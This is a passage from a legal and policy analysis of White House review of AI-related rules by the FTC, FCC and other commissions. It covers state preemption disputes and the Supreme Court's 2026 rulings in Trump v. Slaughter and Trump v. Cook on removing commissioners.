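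The attorneys general overstated their case when they wrote that adjustments to prevent discrimination never reduce accuracy. Fixing a score that is wrong because the training data included too few older workers makes it more accurate, but forcing every group to pass at the same rate may not if the groups differ in the qualifications the job requires.

Other critics saw a threat to free speech. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the government acting as "the arbiter of truth". Sayyed noted that the FTC's examples all concern aims such as equity, while a footnote exempts output limits for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the Constitution does not protect. Yet an undisclosed refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. Arnold &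 Porter expected the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect.

A policy statement is not binding, but companies and states may follow it anyway to avoid trouble. In a 2024 dissent quoted by TechFreedom, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, wrote that agencies go too far when they announce "de facto rules through an ostensibly nonbinding Policy Statement". To create binding duties, the FTC would have to use the slower rulemaking procedure that Congress set for it, which includes an advance notice and informal hearings. OIRA could review the rule at each stage.

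The proposed statement also seems to fall within OIRA's remit, which includes guidance documents. It would probably count as significant, since its legal theory is new and it challenges state laws. But it is unclear whether OIRA reviewed it. The FTC did not mention a review in its announcement, and the Federal Register's data on the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) leave the significance field blank, which does not show whether a review took place. A review would have added less control than usual because the President had already ordered the statement and set its direction. OIRA could mainly have influenced the details, such as how prominent a disclosure must be.

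### The FCC's inquiry into state AI laws

The FCC began reviewing state AI laws before Executive Order 14365. In July 2025, Trump's AI Action Plan called on it to assess whether such laws conflict with its mandate. Carr included the question in a plan to speed up the building of wired networks by preempting state and local laws. The FCC took up that plan on September 30. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations* quotes Carr as saying that the FCC can step in when a state prohibits "modern infrastructure", so the inquiry would look for AI laws that discourage investment in it. The FCC also asked whether it should preempt such laws without waiting for a company to challenge one.

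Twenty-three state attorneys general objected to FCC preemption of state AI laws. Their states' laws cover matters such as the use of AI to set rents, new kinds of consumer scams and people's right to opt out of automated decisions. The attorneys general wrote that none of these is "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks", according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. Three advocacy groups, including the privacy group EPIC, argued in December 2025 that Congress had never given the FCC power to preempt state AI rules (EPIC, 2026).

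The FCC's legal position is weaker than the FTC's. Section 5 clearly applies to companies that sell AI to consumers, and the dispute is over whether it displaces state laws. The FCC would first have to show that it has any authority over AI developers, and Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* notes that it had never claimed any. The Congressional Research Service, cited in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), found that the FCC can preempt state law on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service. The Supreme Court ruled against the FCC in 1986, holding that an agency can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it. The FCC might have the authority to preempt an AI law that actually stopped a company from laying cable, but a law on automated hiring is much further from its jurisdiction.

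On December 12, 2025, the day after Trump signed the order, Carr announced that the FCC would open the proceeding on a national disclosure standard, as Roy reported in *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (2025). Carr repeated the promise to senators five days later and said "We're open-minded on where that goes", according to FedScoop. The FCC does not appear to have opened that proceeding by early December 2026. In its September inquiry, the FCC asked which state laws get in the way of networks, not what AI developers should disclose, so that inquiry was not a substitute.

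Notices of inquiry are subject to OIRA review, but it is unclear whether OIRA reviewed the September notice. A proposal for a national disclosure standard would almost certainly need review.

### Decisions in single cases

OIRA does not review a commission's decisions about individual companies, even when those decisions change AI policy. On December 22, 2025, the FTC reopened and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The FTC had accused Rytr of giving customers the means to produce fake product reviews, and the order barred the company from offering a review-writing service. According to PPC Land, the FTC later cited the reversal in its proposed policy statement as a sign that it was taking care not to burden AI innovation.

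The FTC did not have to send the Rytr decision to OIRA because it settled the obligations of one company, although other companies could infer from it what the FTC was likely to tolerate. A general rule allowing review-writing tools would probably have required OIRA review.

New leadership explains the reversal better than Executive Order 14215 does. Ferguson had voted against the Rytr case in 2024, when Democrats held the majority, and was chairman by the time the FTC dropped the order. The White House had also told the FTC, in the AI Action Plan rather than through OIRA, to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation.

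The same distinction could matter for AI-generated voices in political phone calls. Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC was considering a conservative group's request to loosen the agency's rules on political robocalls, including those with AI voices, before the November elections. An exemption for one applicant could count as a decision in an individual case, while a significant new rule for all callers would be subject to OIRA review. Likewise, if the FTC adopts its policy statement, OIRA could review the statement but not the cases the FTC then brings against AI companies.

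## The legal debate over presidential control and the Supreme Court's ruling of June 2026

For the first 16 months of Executive Order 14215, it was unclear what the President could lawfully do to a commissioner who refused to submit a draft rule. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court largely settled the question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, under which the President can dismiss the commissioner. The case arose from a firing at the FTC, and the Court did not rule on the order or on OIRA review.

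The debate concerns four powers that are easy to run together:

- dismissing commissioners at will, meaning for any reason or none;
- requiring them to submit draft rules for review;
- dictating what a rule says;
- binding them to the President's reading of the law, which Section 7 of the order claims to do.

A President could have some of these powers without the others.

### The law before 2026

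*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) was the leading case on dismissing commissioners for 91 years. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without giving a cause, although the statute allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for back pay and won unanimously in the Supreme Court.

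Nine years earlier, in *Myers v. United States*, the Court had held that the President could fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1935 the justices treated the FTC differently because its work was "predominantly quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The FTC filled in the details of a general law, heard cases and reported to Congress, so in their view it held no part of the executive power. They added that an official whom someone else can fire at will "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" from that person.

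The 1935 ruling in *Humphrey's Executor* did not settle whether the President could ask to see a commission's drafts. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the President could extend Executive Order 12866 to independent agencies even while that ruling stood. Harvard law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended a similar result in 2021. They argued that statutes allowing the President to dismiss a commissioner for inefficiency or neglect of duty must also give the President some authority to supervise the commissioner's work, which can include reviewing rules.

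Other scholars started from the fact that Congress usually gives rulemaking power to an agency, not to the President. Kevin Stack argued in 2006 that the President cannot direct how an agency uses such a power unless the statute says so. Peter Strauss argued a year later that the President oversees the agencies but is not "the decider". On this view, the White House may question and criticize a draft, but the agency has the final say. This is a strong argument against letting the White House rewrite a rule, but a much weaker one against only requiring agencies to show it the rule first.

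### Section 7 and the Federal Election Commission

Section 7 of the order makes the legal opinions of the President and the Attorney General binding on all executive branch employees. Employees may not present a contrary interpretation of the law as the government's position in regulations, guidance or court cases unless the President or the Attorney General authorizes it.

Three national committees of the Democratic Party sued over Section 7 on February 28, 2025. They were worried about the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law and has an even number of seats so that neither party can control it. If the section applied to the commission, the president, who leads one party, could decide what the law required of the other.

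Judge Amir Ali dismissed the suit on June 3, 2025, without deciding whether Section 7 was lawful. The President and the Attorney General had not told the commission how to read any election law, and Ali ruled that the chance of their doing so was too uncertain to count as an injury. The committees could return to court if that changed.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump took office in January 2025. Lina Khan, the outgoing chair, resigned, and in March Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or malfeasance. Slaughter sued. A district court ordered the government to let her return to work, because *Humphrey's Executor* had upheld the FTC Act's limits on firing commissioners. The Supreme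 Court suspended that order and took the case before the appeals court had finished with it.

Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for a majority of six. The Constitution vests "the executive Power" in one President, who cannot carry out every law alone and so needs officers to help. Those officers use the President's power. If they could use it "against his wishes", Roberts reasoned, the President would not really be in charge, and voters would not know whom to blame. The President must therefore be able to dismiss them. Roberts found the same view in the First Congress, which assumed in its 1789 laws creating the first departments that the President could remove their heads.

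According to Roberts, the FTC clearly carries out the law. It writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues in federal court, where it has won penalties in the billions of dollars. The Court had also said in 1988 that even the powers the FTC had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. Roberts concluded that little was left of *Humphrey's Executor* and overruled what remained.

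Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution's only explicit provision on removing officials is impeachment, which belongs to Congress. In 1789 the House debated whether the President needed the Senate's consent to remove an officer, but not whether Congress could limit the President's reasons. Congress has written for-cause removal clauses for commissions since 1887, when it set up the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads, and Presidents of both parties have signed them into law.

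The dissent has the better evidence about 1789. Even Saikrishna Prakash, whose work Roberts cited, concluded in 2006 that the First Congress did not deny itself the power to modify the President's removal power. Roberts answered that Congress cannot limit a power the Constitution gives the President, but he inferred this more from the result of the 1789 debate than from what members discussed. The majority's argument about the FTC itself is stronger. Sotomayor did not defend the 1935 Court's statement that the FTC had no executive power, and relied on later cases that had allowed some removal protection for officials with executive power.

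Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress has also given commissions the power to make rules and judge disputes, which the President can now effectively control. Gorsuch listed OIRA review, including its extension by Executive Order 14215, among the ways Presidents can increase their influence. He wrote that a company the White House dislikes might survive an FCC investigation and then face an FTC rule against one of its long-standing practices. Because Congress would probably need a veto-proof majority to take these powers back, he urged the courts to limit how much power Congress may delegate. If courts did so, commissions would find it harder to regulate AI under broad statutes written decades ago.

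The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court, or lower-ranking officers and civil servants, from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. The Court also did not rule on whether the rest of the FTC's statute survives without the for-cause clause, though in earlier cases it had struck down only the clause. In *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*, the law firm Paul, Weiss expects companies to use this uncertainty to challenge existing rules, orders and settlements.

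For the SEC and FCC, whose statutes have no for-cause clause, the ruling removes the assumption that their commissioners were protected anyway.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, could stay in office while challenging her dismissal. Trump had tried to remove her in August 2025 over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports the main holdings that Congress may protect Fed governors from dismissal without cause, that the President must give a governor notice and a chance to respond, and that courts may review the dismissal. The courts have yet to decide whether the allegations are true or would be sufficient cause. Axios' *2 Supreme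 Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) noted that a President who builds a more careful case could still remove a governor.

Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, based the exception on history. Early Congresses had created the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the money supply and operated largely outside the President's control. Roberts concluded from this that politics should not interfere with monetary policy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented and saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

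The Fed also regulates banks, and Sotomayor pointed out that it can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. According to Jones Day (2026), it is still an open question how far the Fed may use such executive power while its governors keep their protection.

Executive Order 14215 exempts the Fed's monetary policy from OIRA review, but not its bank regulation. If the Fed wrote a significant rule on how banks may use AI to decide who gets a loan, the order would require it to send the draft to OIRA. If the governors refused, the President would have to show that defying the order was cause for firing them. The Court said that cause depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The governors could argue that the order does not legally bind them, and a court could keep them in office while it decided.

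A later court might hold that the protection covers only monetary policy, but it would then face Peter Shane's objection that governors cannot be "half-fired".

### How the power to dismiss strengthens review

Suppose three of five FTC commissioners want to publish a significant rule on AI chatbots without sending it to OIRA. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order, so the President would have to act against the commissioners.

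Before *Slaughter*, the President would have needed cause to dismiss the commissioners. The White House could have argued, drawing on Sunstein and Vermeule, that ignoring the order was neglect of duty. The commissioners could have replied that their duty was to the statute, which does not mention OIRA, and a court that agreed could have reinstated them. Since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss all three without giving a reason, and they would have no for-cause clause to rely on in court. The commissioners know this before they vote, so they will probably send OIRA the draft. The justices of 1935 had expected the threat of dismissal to have this effect.

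The threat of dismissal has limits, because a commissioner willing to lose the job can still refuse. Dismissal also would not cancel a rule the commission had already published, and the remaining members would normally have to repeal it through a new rulemaking.

The threat of dismissal predated the ruling. Trump had been firing commissioners since early 2025, and the Court had let Slaughter's dismissal and others take effect while the lawsuits continued. Commissions had been sending drafts to OIRA for more than a year by the time of the decision. The ruling will matter most when a new President faces a commission with a majority appointed by a predecessor, because that President will not have to wait for terms to expire to replace its members.

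Susan Dudley, the former OIRA administrator, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Independent Agencies Get a Second Opinion* that the decision affirms the President's ability to oversee these agencies' rules. Her claim goes a little beyond what the Court decided, but it follows from the Court's reasoning. According to Dudley, the old exemption from review rested partly on the idea that commissioners whom the President could not fire should also be free from review of their policies. Without that rationale, opponents of review have to rely on the statutes that give rulemaking to the commissions, but commissions that must submit a draft for review still decide on the rule themselves.

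### Dictating a rule and interpreting the law

The Supreme Court decided only that the President may dismiss commissioners. It is less clear whether the President may also dictate what a rule says. Roberts's reasoning supports that power, because if commissioners use the President's power, it would be strange to let them use it in a way the President has forbidden.

The power to dismiss an officer has not always included the power to control the officer's decisions. Sotomayor quoted President Thomas Jefferson, who wrote in 1808 that he had "no right to interfere in the least" with the work of the Comptroller of the Treasury, an officer with no formal protection from dismissal. In *Myers*, the case Roberts relied on most, Chief Justice William Howard Taft similarly thought Congress might entrust a duty so specifically to one officer that the President could not overrule the officer's decision,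 but could still dismiss the officer afterward.

If the President can dismiss commissioners but not direct their decisions, an AI rule still needs a majority of commissioners and a justification that fits the statute. Judges would probably strike down a rule justified only by a White House order. The distinction matters less in daily practice, because a commissioner who receives a list of changes from OIRA knows that refusing them could lead to dismissal.

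*Slaughter* also makes Section 7 easier to enforce, because a commissioner who rejects the Attorney General's reading of a statute now risks dismissal. But the Attorney General's reading does not bind judges. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that courts must defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. If the Attorney General declared that the FTC Act displaces Colorado's AI law, Section 7 would require the FTC to take the same position. Colorado could still contest it, and a judge would have to interpret the Act independently. The order might help Colorado's case, because judges can still give some weight to an agency's expertise, and they would have less reason to do so if the reading came from the White House.

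### Better analysis or wider swings

Dudley argues mainly that review leads to better policy. Independent agencies' rules affect society as much as other agencies' rules do, but their analysis has tended to be weaker because it did not have to meet OIRA's standards. The SEC's 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, for example, put no dollar figure on its benefits. Dudley also values accountability, since voters can hold a President responsible for a rule more easily than they can a commissioner.

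But Dudley worries that policy will swing more widely from one President to the next. The law firm Gibson Dunn predicts the same in *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), and expects more direct White House influence over the FTC's consumer protection work. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, told NPR that Presidents of both parties would probably use their new power. After a company spends a year adapting its AI products to one administration's rules, the next administration may want the opposite.

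Even before the ruling, the FTC's priorities shifted with each administration, as Sotomayor acknowledged, and the SEC dropped its AI proposal soon after a change of leadership. The ruling threatens the remaining source of continuity, which was that commissioners from the other party stayed on, knew the work and could dissent. A statute can reserve seats for both parties, but a President can get around it by firing every commissioner from one party, as Trump did at the FTC.

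The loss of expertise is harder to judge. Gorsuch doubted that neutral experts had ever run these agencies. His example was Humphrey, a defeated Senate candidate who seems to have got the job through party loyalty and had ties to the lumber industry, which the FTC had investigated. His point about commissioners is fair, but an agency's staff hold much of its technical knowledge. If courts extend *Slaughter* to civil servants, the damage to expertise could be much greater.

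Dudley's case for better analysis does not depend on letting the President dismiss commissioners at will. Congress could require every commission to do a cost-benefit analysis and have OIRA check it, while leaving the decision to the commissioners. The wider policy swings come from the President's control over who the commissioners are and what they decide.

### A new federal AI commission

The Court has not considered a commission for AI, but its reasoning implies that if Congress created one with the power to license models, write binding rules or fine developers, the President could almost certainly dismiss its members at will, even if the statute limited removal. The commission would also have to send its significant rules to OIRA under the current order.

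A body with weaker powers might keep more independence. Roberts wrote that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. The President might therefore be unable to fire the members of an institute that tested AI models and reported the results to Congress, but such an institute could not order a company to withdraw a dangerous model.

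Congress could also use voting rules to make a commission harder for the President to control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority to act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to adopt a rule, three members from the President's party would need the vote of at least one member of the other party. If the President fired both members of the other party, the commission could not adopt any rules. The supermajority requirement would therefore restrain a President who wanted new AI rules, but it would also make it easy for a President to block them.
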